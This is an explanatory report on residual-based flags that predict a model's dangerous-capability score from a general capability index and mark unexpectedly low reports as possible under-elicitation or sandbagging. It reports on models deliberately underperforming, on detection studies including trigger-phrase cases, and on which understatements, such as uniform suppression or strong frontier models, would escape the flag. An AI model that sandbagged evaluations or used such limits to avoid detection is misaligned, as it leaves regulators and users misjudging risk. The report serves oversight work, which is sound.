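# False alarms and misses when AI evaluation reports are flagged for unexpectedly low dangerous-capability scores

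## What a residual-based flag is and how it can be wrong

AI developers test their models for skills that could enable serious harm, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons work or autonomous AI research, and some publish the scores. A residual-based flag is a statistical check on a published score. An outsider, such as a regulator, predicts the score from the model's general capability and subtracts the prediction from the reported score. The difference is the residual. If it is far enough below zero, the outsider flags the report for a closer look.

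The check relies on the fact that models good at mathematics, science and programming tend to be good at hacking too. A surprisingly low hacking score can mean that the developer tested carelessly, that somebody (possibly the model itself) held the score down, or that the model is poor at hacking. The residual may be the same in all three cases, so a flag doesn't prove any of them. A regulator who relied on such flags would mark some honest reports and pass some that understate the model's hacking ability.

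### Why a reported score is a lower bound

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes evaluations as structured tests of what a model can do in a given domain. In a cyber test, for example, the model may have to exploit a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden text. The dangerous-capability score is usually the share of such tasks the model solves.

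A model that scores 40% can solve at least 40% of the tasks, and it might solve more with better elicitation, which means better prompts, better tools, more attempts, a larger computing budget or some extra training. The number of attempts alone can change a score a lot. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a survey of public cyber results by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists tests that allow one attempt per task, an Anthropic test that allows eight and an OpenAI test that allows twelve. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in twelve.

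Developers nonetheless want to conclude from a test that the model can do no more than it showed. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. To treat the lower bound from a test as an upper bound, developers need to argue that the elicitation was good enough. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to check whether a low score reflects limited ability, a refusal to answer or "sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance by the model). Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's view that humans could instruct a model to temporarily lower its performance on dangerous-capability assessments, or that a model could choose to do so by itself.

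Low scores are also convenient for developers. Under the safety frameworks that several large developers have published, a model that reaches a specified dangerous capability needs safeguards, or a further risk assessment, before the developer can deploy it. Frontier Model Forum also describes a less demanding route to approval, in which the developer shows that a new model is broadly weaker than one already judged safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, also tend to assume that a model which does not show a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) points out that if the model does have the capability, the developer may deploy it with too few safeguards, and users and third parties will not understand the risk.

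A score can be too low without fraud. Good elicitation takes skilled people and computing time, and a developer that stops early saves both and gets a more convenient score. Much of the testing remains inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, so it is hard for outsiders to notice when a developer has stopped early.

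### How the flag works

The regulator first needs a general capability index, which is one number per model estimated from many ordinary benchmarks. The main public one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its scale is arbitrary: Epoch AI fixes the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other value is relative to those two. The formula behind the index comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* retains it:

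score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Ho and colleagues estimated these values together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score rises with capability around that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model's capability must rise by about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

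The formula describes an S-shaped curve, which becomes a straight line on the logit scale. The logit of a score p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 73% has a logit of about 1 and 88% has a logit of about 2. Taking the logit of both sides gives

logit(score) = slope × (capability − difficulty)

Residuals are also more comparable on the logit scale than in percentage points. A fall from 77% to 67% is about 0.5 logits, whereas a fall from 97% to 87% is about 1.6, because the share of failed tasks has more than quadrupled. Scores of 0% and 100% have no finite logit, so Epoch AI moves them to 0.1% and 99.9% in its own fitting. A regulator would need a similar rule, and the replacement values it chose would affect the size of the residuals, since 0.1% has a logit of −6.9 and 1% has a logit of −4.6.

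Once it has the index, the regulator collects reference models, which are models that developers have already tested on the same dangerous-capability test. It plots the logit of each model's score against that model's index value and fits a straight line, which gives the test's slope and difficulty. The line's height at the new model's index value is the prediction. The regulator then converts the reported score to a logit, subtracts the prediction and flags the report if the result is below a threshold chosen in advance. Each threshold has a stated rate, which is the share of adequately elicited reports it would flag if the assumptions behind the prediction held.

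Two of those assumptions concern the data. The index should not include the dangerous-capability test itself, because a suppressed score would then also lower the prediction. The ECI nearly meets this condition for cyber tests because, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, its pool contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. The reference scores should also come from adequate elicitation. If every developer under-tested by the same amount, the line would be too low, and an equally weak new report would look normal.

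The formula also assumes that one number can summarise a model. Ho and colleagues say outright that it cannot, but make the assumption for simplicity. Their residuals show where it fails. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, the formula predicted too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models scored below their predictions and Gemini models scored above them. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. A regulator who applied the flag to GeoBench might have marked some of Anthropic's reports, though nobody suspects the company of hiding an ability to interpret images. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) instead predicts a missing score from a model's results on other benchmarks, and finds that the dominant variation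 in an 84-by-133 table of public scores has two dimensions. Using a second number per model might therefore remove some of the effect of specialisation from the residuals.

### A worked example

All figures in the following example are invented. Twelve reference models, with index values from 139 to 161 in steps of 2, have taken the same cyber test. Their scores, in logits, scatter around a line that rises by 0.15 per index point and crosses zero at 157. The slope lies between the two real ones above, and the residual standard deviation is 0.6 logits. A developer now reports on a new model with an index value of 165, four points above the highest reference model.

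| Index value | Predicted logit | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 139 (weakest reference model) | −2.7 | 6% |
| 157 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 161 (strongest reference model) | 0.6 | 65% |
| 165 (new model) | 1.2 | 77% |

The prediction for the new model is 0.15 × (165 − 157) = 1.2 logits, or 77%. Scores within one residual standard deviation of the prediction run from 65% to 86%, which gives a rough idea of how far an ordinary, honest score can fall from it. Suppose the developer reports 50%. The logit of 50% is 0, so the residual is −1.2 logits, or two standard deviations below the line. If the threshold is 1 logit below the prediction, the regulator flags every score under 55%, including this one. If the threshold is 1.5 logits below, the regulator flags only scores under 43%, and the report passes. Both thresholds are only illustrations.

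### The four outcomes

A report is under-elicited if its score is lower than competent elicitation would have reached, whatever the cause, and adequately elicited otherwise. A flag is right if the report is under-elicited, but the regulator cannot see the score that competent elicitation would have reached. In practice, the regulator would also have to decide how large a shortfall counts, since a gap of half a percentage point is too small to matter.

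| | Adequately elicited report | Under-elicited report |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag** (residual below the threshold) | False alarm | Detection |
| **No flag** | Correct pass | Miss |

The false-alarm rate is the share of adequately elicited reports that receive a flag. The detection rate is the share of under-elicited reports that receive one, and the miss rate is one minus the detection rate. The base rate is the share of all reports that are under-elicited. Neither error rate includes the base rate, but it is needed to judge how likely a flag is to be correct. If very few reports are under-elicited, most flags will be false alarms even when the detection rate is high.

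In logits, the residual is the sum of two differences:

residual = (competent score − predicted score) − (competent score − reported score)

The first bracket is the model's own departure from the line, through specialisation or chance. The second is the elicitation gap. The regulator observes only the total. In the example, the threshold is 1 logit below the prediction, so a reported score of 50% is flagged. That score could come from a model that is weak at hacking and would score 50% however well it was tested. The first bracket is then −1.2, the gap is zero and the flag is a false alarm. The score could also come from a typical model that would have reached 77% with proper testing, in which case the flag is a detection.

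Misses happen when a model is better at hacking than its index value suggests. Suppose the new model would have scored 90% with competent elicitation, a logit of 2.2, but the developer reports 70%, a logit of 0.85. The elicitation gap is 1.35 logits, larger than in the detected case, but the residual is only −0.35. That is well within the ordinary scatter, so the report is not flagged. Developers therefore have the most room to understate hacking ability when a model is unusually good at it, and these are the models a regulator would most want to know about.

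"Competent elicitation" here means the score that a skilled team, independent of the developer, would reach with suitable prompts and tools, a realistic number of attempts and, where it helps, fine-tuning, not the highest score that anyone might ever extract. Redwood Research uses a similar standard for misuse by humans, asking whether the testers are at least as capable as the adversaries they stand in for.

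That score is rarely known. To measure it, an independent team needs a good deal of time and access to the model, often in a version without its usual refusals. Outside scrutiny can also be lighter. METR, an evaluation organisation, assessed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. For that review, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, and drew on non-public evidence. A regulator could follow up a flag in a similar way. But answers to questions do not produce a second score, and without one nobody can say for certain which column of the table a report belongs in. A tally of past flags would therefore not be enough to measure the error rates.

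### Whether anyone runs such a flag

Searches of the research literature, the web and the news found no institute or regulator that flags developers' reports in this way. The searches did not cover how the European Union's AI Office works in practice, and any body could use such a flag without announcing it. Redwood Research does list a departure from earlier scaling trends as a possible sign of sandbagging, but cautions that many capabilities may be so unpredictable that a departure is poor evidence.

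Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe the closest published method in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a paper with two co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible on a test of harmful requests, then looked for improbable patterns in the individual answers, such as failures on easy items alongside successes on hard ones. They set the cutoff to flag 10% of 171 genuine models, and called that figure a policy choice about how many models an auditor would re-examine needlessly. At that cutoff, the method caught 90% of runs in which the model changed its behaviour only in its weakest category of harm and 97% of runs in which a trigger phrase set off the change, but only 35% of runs in which the model was cautious throughout. Adding a comparison with the model's own earlier results raised detection to between 94% and 97%.

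Those figures do not carry over to a residual-based flag. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had the model's answer to every question and, for the added comparison, an earlier measurement of the same model. A regulator reading a report may have only a total score, and a uniform reduction leaves the pattern of answers looking ordinary. The experiments also tested refusals rather than dangerous skills, and the models were following a prompt and had not been trained to evade detection.

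Other work uses residuals to look for scores that are too high. *DualEval* (2026) compares a model's result on each test item with the expected result and treats large positive residuals as possible signs that the item had leaked into the training data. Epoch AI's cyber survey also started from a suspicion of overstatement, in this case that Anthropic had exaggerated the hacking skills of its Claude Mythos models. The survey put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber scores, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and concluded that the jump in writing exploits was real. It compared the model with the trend over time, not with the model's own general capability. Epoch AI also publishes a general capability index and a separate Cyber ECI, which is built with 34 additional cyber benchmarks. A model that scores far lower on the Cyber ECI than on the general index would be an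 obvious candidate for a flag, but Epoch AI presents its domain indices as a way to see how the choice of benchmarks affects a model's score.

Any such flag also needs a published score. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and found published safety results for 31 of them. That count includes tests of toxicity and privacy as well as dangerous capabilities. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 of the models, though the companies may have tested them privately.

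## How closely general capability predicts dangerous-capability scores

The worked example assumes that honest scores scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 0.6 logits. The usefulness of the flag depends heavily on that number. If the threshold stays 1 logit below the prediction, the scatter is normally distributed and the line is exactly right, the regulator would flag 4.8% of adequately elicited reports. That share would fall to 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.4 logits and rise to 10.6% with 0.8. Most of the evidence on the real size of the scatter comes from ordinary benchmarks, such as exam questions and programming tasks.

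### Predicting one score from many others

The method comes from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's 2024 paper, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They wanted to forecast the capabilities of larger models without paying to train a series of models of increasing size. They collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They then applied principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated scores with a few weighted sums ("components") that retain as much of the variation as possible.

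The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpreted the first as general capability because it was a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second gave most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third to programming. To predict a result on another test, they modelled the logit of that result as a linear function of the components. A regulator using the ECI would make nearly the same calculation, with one number per model instead of several.

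Their most encouraging result for a regulator is their prediction of GPT-4's scores on agent tests, in which a model works through a task in many steps. They used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 and describe the prediction as precise. A regulator also has to predict a strong model's scores from weaker models. But GPT-4 is a single case, and the prediction relied heavily on programming skill, which would be only one of many components in a single general index.

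Ho and colleagues checked how well one number does across their 38 benchmarks. Their measure is R-squared, the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for:

R-squared = 1 − (variance of the residuals / variance of the scores)

R-squared equals 1 if every prediction is exact and 0 if the predictions are no better than always guessing the average. The mean R-squared was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy of the predictions, because Ho and colleagues estimated each model's capability partly from the scores they then predicted. A dangerous-capability test with twelve reference models, as in the worked example, would have had too few scores to be included in either average.

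Rank correlations, which compare only the order in which two tests place the models, show a similar pattern. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the ECI, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96, but the index includes each of those benchmarks. The median between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, and it fell to 0.68 when the two came from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. The 0.68 figure is probably the better guide for a hacking test that the index doesn't include.

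When few models do well on a benchmark, as can happen with new tests, most of the data lie on the flat lower part of the S-curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the benchmark's difficulty. A regulator whose method had the same flaw would predict too low a score for a strong new model, and so would be less likely to flag a report with under-elicited scores.

### Why R-squared overstates accuracy at the frontier

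R-squared depends on which models the analyst includes. If they range from very weak to very strong, the scores vary widely and even a crude prediction accounts for most of the variation. Among models of similar strength, the scores vary less, so the same prediction error is a much larger share of the variation and R-squared is lower.

The following table uses the worked example to show how large the effect is. Every row has the same slope, 0.15 logits per index point, and the same residual standard deviation, 0.6 logits. Only the range of models changes, and the models are still spaced two index points apart.

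| Index values of the models | Number of models | Expected R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 121 to 161 | 21 | 0.90 |
| 139 to 161 (the worked example) | 12 | 0.75 |
| 155 to 161 | 4 | 0.24 |

The same prediction error can therefore produce an R-squared of 0.90 or 0.24. The worked example's R-squared of 0.75 is close to the averages that Ho and colleagues report, so their results are compatible with a residual spread of 0.6 logits, or with a larger spread over a wider range of models.

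Epoch AI also warns that its correlations between benchmarks depend on how widely the models range in capability. A METR time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Epoch AI's time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Its Fiction.liveBench data cover only models released since December 2024, and benchmarks might well rank some of those differently.

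*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, reports an average rank correlation of 0.64 between 19 reasoning tasks, based on the scores of 4,395 models. The average fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score predicted by model size. Some of the agreement between tasks thus comes from comparing small models with large ones, which is of little help to a regulator whose reports all concern large models. Such a regulator would do better to ask for the residual standard deviation among recent models, in logits, than for R-squared.

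### Differences between developers

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a pattern in the residuals that differs by developer, which would not be expected if they were pure noise. The analysis applies principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI, using only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and fills in missing results with estimates. The first component accounts for about half of the variation and again represents general capability.

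The second component is much smaller. When Epoch AI compared it with the components of random data of the same shape, it was only borderline significant, and all the later components were consistent with noise. Tests of office work and computer use, such as The Agent Company and OSWorld, have high positive weights on the second component, while tests of video understanding, visual physics and very hard mathematics have negative weights. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values on it are all Anthropic's Claude models. The five with the lowest are all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. The developer differences that Ho and colleagues saw on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench follow the same pattern.

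This could matter for cyber reports because hacking tests, like tests of computer use, often require a model to work with tools over many steps. If hacking scores depend on the second component in the same way, honest OpenAI reports would tend to fall below the line and honest Anthropic reports above it. A regulator would then raise more false alarms about OpenAI and miss more under-elicited reports from Anthropic. Whether this happens is unknown, because none of the benchmarks with the largest weights is a cyber test.

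Epoch AI also considers two explanations for why scores rise together. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability determines performance on very different tasks, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" explanation, developers work on each skill separately, and the scores rise together because customers want models that are good at everything. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as a small piece of evidence for the contingent explanation.

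The flag is much stronger if the deep explanation is right, because there would be few innocent reasons for a capable model to be poor at hacking. Under the contingent explanation, a developer could get an honestly low hacking score by not training the model for hacking. The past correlation would also weaken if developers' priorities diverged, for example if some began to remove dangerous material from their training data. A regulator could partly check for this by asking what the developer trained the model to do.

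### The Cyber ECI as a ready-made residual

Epoch AI already publishes numbers that resemble residuals. Its domain-specific indices measure a model's capability at one kind of task on the same scale as the general index, the ECI. To calculate one, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed at their values from the general ECI, then re-estimates the models' capabilities using only scores from within the domain. A small penalty keeps the estimates from becoming extreme. In Epoch AI's example, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160.

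The Cyber ECI needs an extra step because the general index has too few cyber benchmarks to hold fixed. Epoch AI first adds cyber benchmarks and refits the whole index, using an older version of its method. It then re-estimates the models' capabilities from their cyber scores alone.

To compute the 90% interval, Epoch AI draws a plausible set of benchmark difficulties and slopes, resamples the model's domain scores with replacement, and re-estimates the model's capability. It typically does this 10,000 times for the ordinary domain indices and 2,000 times for the Cyber ECI. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of these estimates.

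A regulator can subtract a model's general index from its Cyber ECI to get a residual in index points. Suppose the new model in the worked example, with a general index of 165, had a Cyber ECI of 157. Its residual would be −8 points, which multiplied by the slope of 0.15 is −1.2 logits, the same as for the developer who reported 50%.

To set the threshold, the regulator needs to know how much the gap varies among honestly tested models. The published interval describes only the uncertainty about one model's cyber ability, so it cannot serve as the threshold. Epoch AI's documentation does not give the variation in the gap, but it links to the processed cyber results, from which an analyst could try to calculate it. Some models, such as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a Cyber ECI but no general one, so the gap is unavailable for them. Epoch AI also scales every domain index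 to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so a shortfall that grew across the whole industry would not show up as a gap.

A more promising use of the Cyber ECI may be to predict the developer's reported score from the model's results on public cyber benchmarks instead of from its general capability. The prediction would be lower for a model that really is weak at hacking, which should reduce false alarms. But if a model held back on every cyber test, the prediction would fall along with the reported score, and the report would not be flagged. Using both the general-capability and cyber-benchmark predictions would help the regulator distinguish careless testing by one developer from a weakness that appears in everyone's tests of the model.

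### Errors on scores left out of the fit

A curve can fit existing data well and still predict new models poorly. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested prediction with a backtest, which uses earlier results to predict later ones that are already known. They divided 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of benchmark scores, into four groups by release date. They fitted an S-curve to the first group to predict the second, then used the first two to predict the third and the first three to predict the fourth. The six benchmarks were ordinary ones, covering skills such as mathematics, answering science questions and following instructions.

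| Predictor | Typical error (root mean square), percentage points |
|---|---|
| First component of the other five benchmarks | 6.8 |
| Elo rating, from users' votes between pairs of answers | 8.0 |
| Computing power used in training | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

Of these predictors, the first component is the closest to a general capability index. Pimpale and colleagues calculated it without the target benchmark, as a regulator should. Predictions based on it had less than half the error of predictions based on release date. This supports comparing a model's reported scores with its general capability rather than with the trend over time.

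Scores in developers' reports would probably scatter more than this. The leaderboard's operators run every model through the same software, so differences in elicitation add little to the errors. Elsewhere in the paper, Pimpale and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with their own simple set of tools, but 62.2% with the best public set known to use the same model. The difference is 1.2 logits, twice the residual standard deviation in the worked example. If a regulator's reference scores mixed such set-ups, much of that difference would appear as scatter. Some of the prediction windows were also as short as two months, so the backtest provides little evidence about predictions further ahead.

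Kearns's main experiment is closer to the regulator's problem because he predicted the scores of strong performers from those of weaker ones. He left out one of the 19 tasks at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He then fitted the relation between those capabilities and scores on the omitted task, using the lowest 80% of scores, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 with his method, 1.473 with a method adapted from Ruan and colleagues, and 3.561 with model size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant.

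Kearns measured these errors on a scale similar to logits, but corrected for guessing and divided by a slope for each task, so converting them to logits is only approximate. The average squared error of 1.156 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.1, nearly twice the 0.6 in the worked example. Two puzzle tasks account for much of that average, and the median task had a squared error of 0.528, or a typical error of about 0.7. The design also exaggerates the difficulty a regulator would face. Kearns chose test models that scored high on the omitted task, which favours models that did better on it than their general capability suggested. A regulator would choose models by general capability, which avoids this bias.

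### Converting the errors to logits

Dividing a small error, expressed as a fraction, by p(1 − p), where p is the score, converts it from percentage points to logits. The divisor is 0.25 at a score of 50% and about 0.18 at 77%, the predicted score in the worked example. Pimpale and colleagues report errors in percentage points, so the conversion applies directly. For Ho and colleagues, the error first has to be estimated from R-squared, which requires assuming how much scores on a benchmark vary between models. The estimate in the table is an assumed standard deviation of 25 percentage points multiplied by the square root of one minus R-squared.

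| Evidence from ordinary benchmarks | Error in percentage points | Logits at a score of 50% | Logits at a score of 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, first component | 6.8 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Pimpale and colleagues, Elo rating | 8.0 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Ho and colleagues, R-squared of 0.81 | 10.9 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Ho and colleagues, R-squared of 0.71 | 13.5 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The value of 0.6 in the worked example is near the upper end of these values and somewhat below Kearns's median, which makes it reasonable for an ordinary benchmark. The lowest values come from uniform testing, which developers' reports do not provide, so a regulator should hesitate to assume a value as low as 0.3.

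### Tests closer to dangerous skills

For autonomous work, the best available evidence comes from METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models METR had measured, then validated it on the rest, with an R-squared of 0.85. Single benchmarks generally did worse, with a median R-squared of 0.62 among the 18 with enough data. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench had negative values, so always guessing the average would have been more accurate.

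Ho and colleagues do not give the residual spread, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. The logarithm of the time horizon rises by 3.69 for each unit on their original capability scale. The capabilities they list for 17 well-known models have a standard deviation of 0.36 units. If the models in the time-horizon fit varied by the same amount, an R-squared of 0.85 would imply that honest models typically fall within a factor of about 1.7 of their predicted horizon. That factor corresponds to about 0.15 units of capability, or roughly 4 points on the ECI. The worked example has the same spread, since 0.6 logits divided by 0.15 logits per point is 4 points. The agreement is partly luck, because the true spread would be larger if the fit included much older models. METR's measure also consists mostly of software tasks, so it may not represent other kinds of autonomous work.

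There is less evidence on hacking. Ho and colleagues included Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, among their 38 benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on Cybench with the same simple tools, which is the kind of uniform data a regulator would want. They used the results to forecast scores of 55% to 66% for January 2026. They also forecast results on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but did not backtest the method on either benchmark. Neither paper reports a residual spread for Cybench, though one could probably be calculated from existing data.

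Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) gives a reason to be cautious about assuming that dangerous skills follow general capability. In May 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, built "precursor" tests of whether a model could reason about itself and about what other people know. It considered these abilities necessary for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of developers or users. In December 2024 it published tests of scheming itself. It later ran 22 models on both sets, 100 times per test, to see whether the precursor scores would have predicted the scheming scores.

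Scores on the precursor tests predicted scores on the scheming tests only weakly to moderately. The easy versions of the precursor tests were somewhat useful, but the hard versions were uninformative or misleading, partly because many models scored zero on them. Apollo Research concluded that the precursor tests were clearly too unreliable for high-stakes decisions and recommended testing the capability of interest directly where possible.

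The same study compared both sets of tests with a general intelligence score from the firm Artificial Analysis. The correlation was 0.816 for the precursor tests but only 0.412 for the scheming tests, and the second figure was not statistically significant. At a correlation of 0.412 (an R-squared of 0.17), knowing a model's general capability would reduce the typical prediction error by only about 9%, compared with 42% for the precursor tests. Apollo Research suggests that the scheming tests partly measure what a model is inclined to do as well as what it can do. A residual-based flag would be of little use on such a test, because a low score could reflect good behaviour.

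Biological weapons work is the domain with the least evidence. Ho and colleagues list no test of it among their benchmarks, Pimpale and colleagues did not forecast one, and Kearns's tasks are puzzles in logic and language. Science questions in the general benchmarks may be related, but a model can know a great deal of biology and still lack the practical skills that such a test measures, or refuse to show them. A regulator who used 0.6 logits for a biological test would be relying on a number taken from other subjects. To get a number for biology, the regulator would need biological test scores from a set of reference models, all tested with similar care.

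## How wide the prediction interval is when there are few frontier models

The false-alarm rates calculated so far assume that the fitted line is exactly right. But the regulator fits it to only twelve models, and another twelve would have given a somewhat different prediction. To allow for that error, the threshold must be further below the prediction than the ordinary scatter alone would require.

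### The formula for the lower limit

A prediction interval is the range in which one new model's score should fall with a given probability. The regulator flags only low scores, so it needs only the lower end. For a line fitted by least squares, the standard formula is

lower limit = prediction − t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − mean)² / Sxx)

Here, n is the number of reference models, and s is their residual standard deviation. x₀ is the new model's index value, "mean" is the average index value of the reference models, and Sxx is the sum of the squared differences between their index values and that average.

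The square root combines independent errors. The 1 represents the new model's departure from the line, which would remain even if the regulator knew the line perfectly. The 1/n represents error in the height of the line at the centre of the data. The last term represents error in the slope, whose effect on the prediction grows in proportion to the distance from the centre.

In the worked example, s is 0.6, the mean is 150 and Sxx is 572. The new model, at 165, is 15 points above the mean.

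| Source of error | Calculation | Size in logits |
|---|---|---|
| The new model's own departure | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Height of the line at the centre | 0.6 / √12 | 0.17 |
| Slope, 15 points from the centre | 15 × 0.6 / √572 | 0.38 |
| Combined | square root of the summed squares | 0.73 |

The multiplier t determines the stated rate. The regulator has to estimate the scatter from twelve residuals, and if the estimate is 0.6, a 90% interval for the true value runs from about 0.44 to 0.96. Student's t distribution allows for this uncertainty by using a larger multiplier when there are fewer models. For twelve models, t is 1.81 at a 5% stated rate and 2.76 at 1%. If the regulator knew the true scatter and it followed a normal distribution, the multiplier for a 5% rate would be 1.645.

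The 5% limit is therefore 1.2 − 1.81 × 0.73 = −0.12 logits, or a score of 47%. The next table adds a smaller reference set of six models, spaced 4 apart from 140 to 160, and an unlimited reference set.

| Reference models | Flag below, at a 5% stated rate | Flag below, at a 1% stated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36% | 12% |
| 12 | 47% | 31% |
| Unlimited | 55% | 45% |

At the 5% rate, the developer who reported 50% would narrowly avoid a flag with twelve reference models, but the regulator would flag the report if it had unlimited data. The earlier example threshold of 1 logit below the prediction also flags honest developers more often than its stated rate of 4.8%. That rate assumes the line is exactly right, and it rises to about 10% once the formula allows for errors in the line and in s.

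A regulator could easily confuse the prediction interval for a single model's score with a confidence interval for the expected score. Epoch AI plots the expected score at each ECI value on three mathematics benchmarks, with a shaded 90% confidence band, and warns that individual models may fall outside the band. In the underlying data, six models with nearly equal ECI values (136.2 to 136.5) scored from 22% to 51% on one of the benchmarks, a mock version of a mathematics competition.

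The formula for a confidence interval leaves out the 1 under the square root. In the worked example, the interval's lower edge would be 61%, and a regulator who used that as the threshold would flag about 16% of adequately elicited reports. More data would push this false alarm rate up towards about half, because the interval would shrink towards the line and about half of adequately elicited models score below the line.

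### How far new models lie beyond the reference range

A regulator will often want to check a model that is stronger than any of the reference models, which is where an error in the slope matters most. For example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set an ECI record of 174. The previous high was 169, for GPT-6 Astra. This 5-point lead over every earlier model is slightly more than the 4 points in the worked example.

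That is also the best case, because it assumes the regulator already has an adequately elicited hacking score for GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI value has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a reference set falls 4 points behind in three to four months. If the strongest reference model were at 161, close to Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 would be 13 points above it.

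The table below applies the worked example's line to models at different distances. All rows use the same twelve reference models and a 5% stated rate.

| Index value of new model | Points beyond the strongest reference model | Predicted score | Flag below | Distance from prediction to limit, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 161 | 0 | 65% | 35% | 1.24 |
| 165 | 4 | 77% | 47% | 1.32 |
| 169 | 8 | 86% | 59% | 1.42 |
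| 174 | 13 | 93% | 73% | 1.57 |

The limit rises as a percentage because the predicted score rises, but the gap between the two, measured in logits, widens. At 174, a developer could understate a typical model's score by over a quarter more, in logits, than at 161 before the regulator flagged the report. These figures also assume that the line stays straight beyond the reference models, because the formula allows for error in the slope but not for a curve.

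The regulator could reduce the slope error by adding weaker models, which would increase Sxx. Suppose it added nine models with index values from 121 to 137, also two points apart. The calculated 5% limit for the new model would rise from 47% to 51%. But the line predicts scores of only 0.5% to 5% for the added models. On a test with 40 tasks, most of them would solve none, one or two, so their scores would provide very little information about the slope.

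### Several models from one developer

The formula treats every reference model as an independent piece of evidence. In practice, models from one developer often share training data, methods and testing tools. Their residuals may therefore lean the same way, as the "Claudiness" pattern suggests. If each developer contributes m models, and the residuals of any two models from the same developer have a correlation of ρ, then

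effective number of models = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the residuals of n models are independent, their average has variance s²/n. Correlation between models from the same developer adds (m − 1) × ρ × s²/n, because each model has m − 1 others from its developer. The variance is therefore 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times as large, as it would be with fewer independent models.

Suppose the twelve reference models come from four developers, with three models each, and the correlation is 0.5. The effective number is then 12 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 6, and the 5% limit falls from 47% to about 36%. If the regulator added more models from the same four developers, each would help less than the last, and the effective number could never exceed 8.

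A real reference set would probably be less balanced. In Epoch AI's table, 15 models released by the end of July 2026 have an ECI of at least 155. Nine are from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and one from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Some are closely related, such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro. With a correlation of 0.5 and unequal group sizes, the 15 models provide about as much information as four independent ones.

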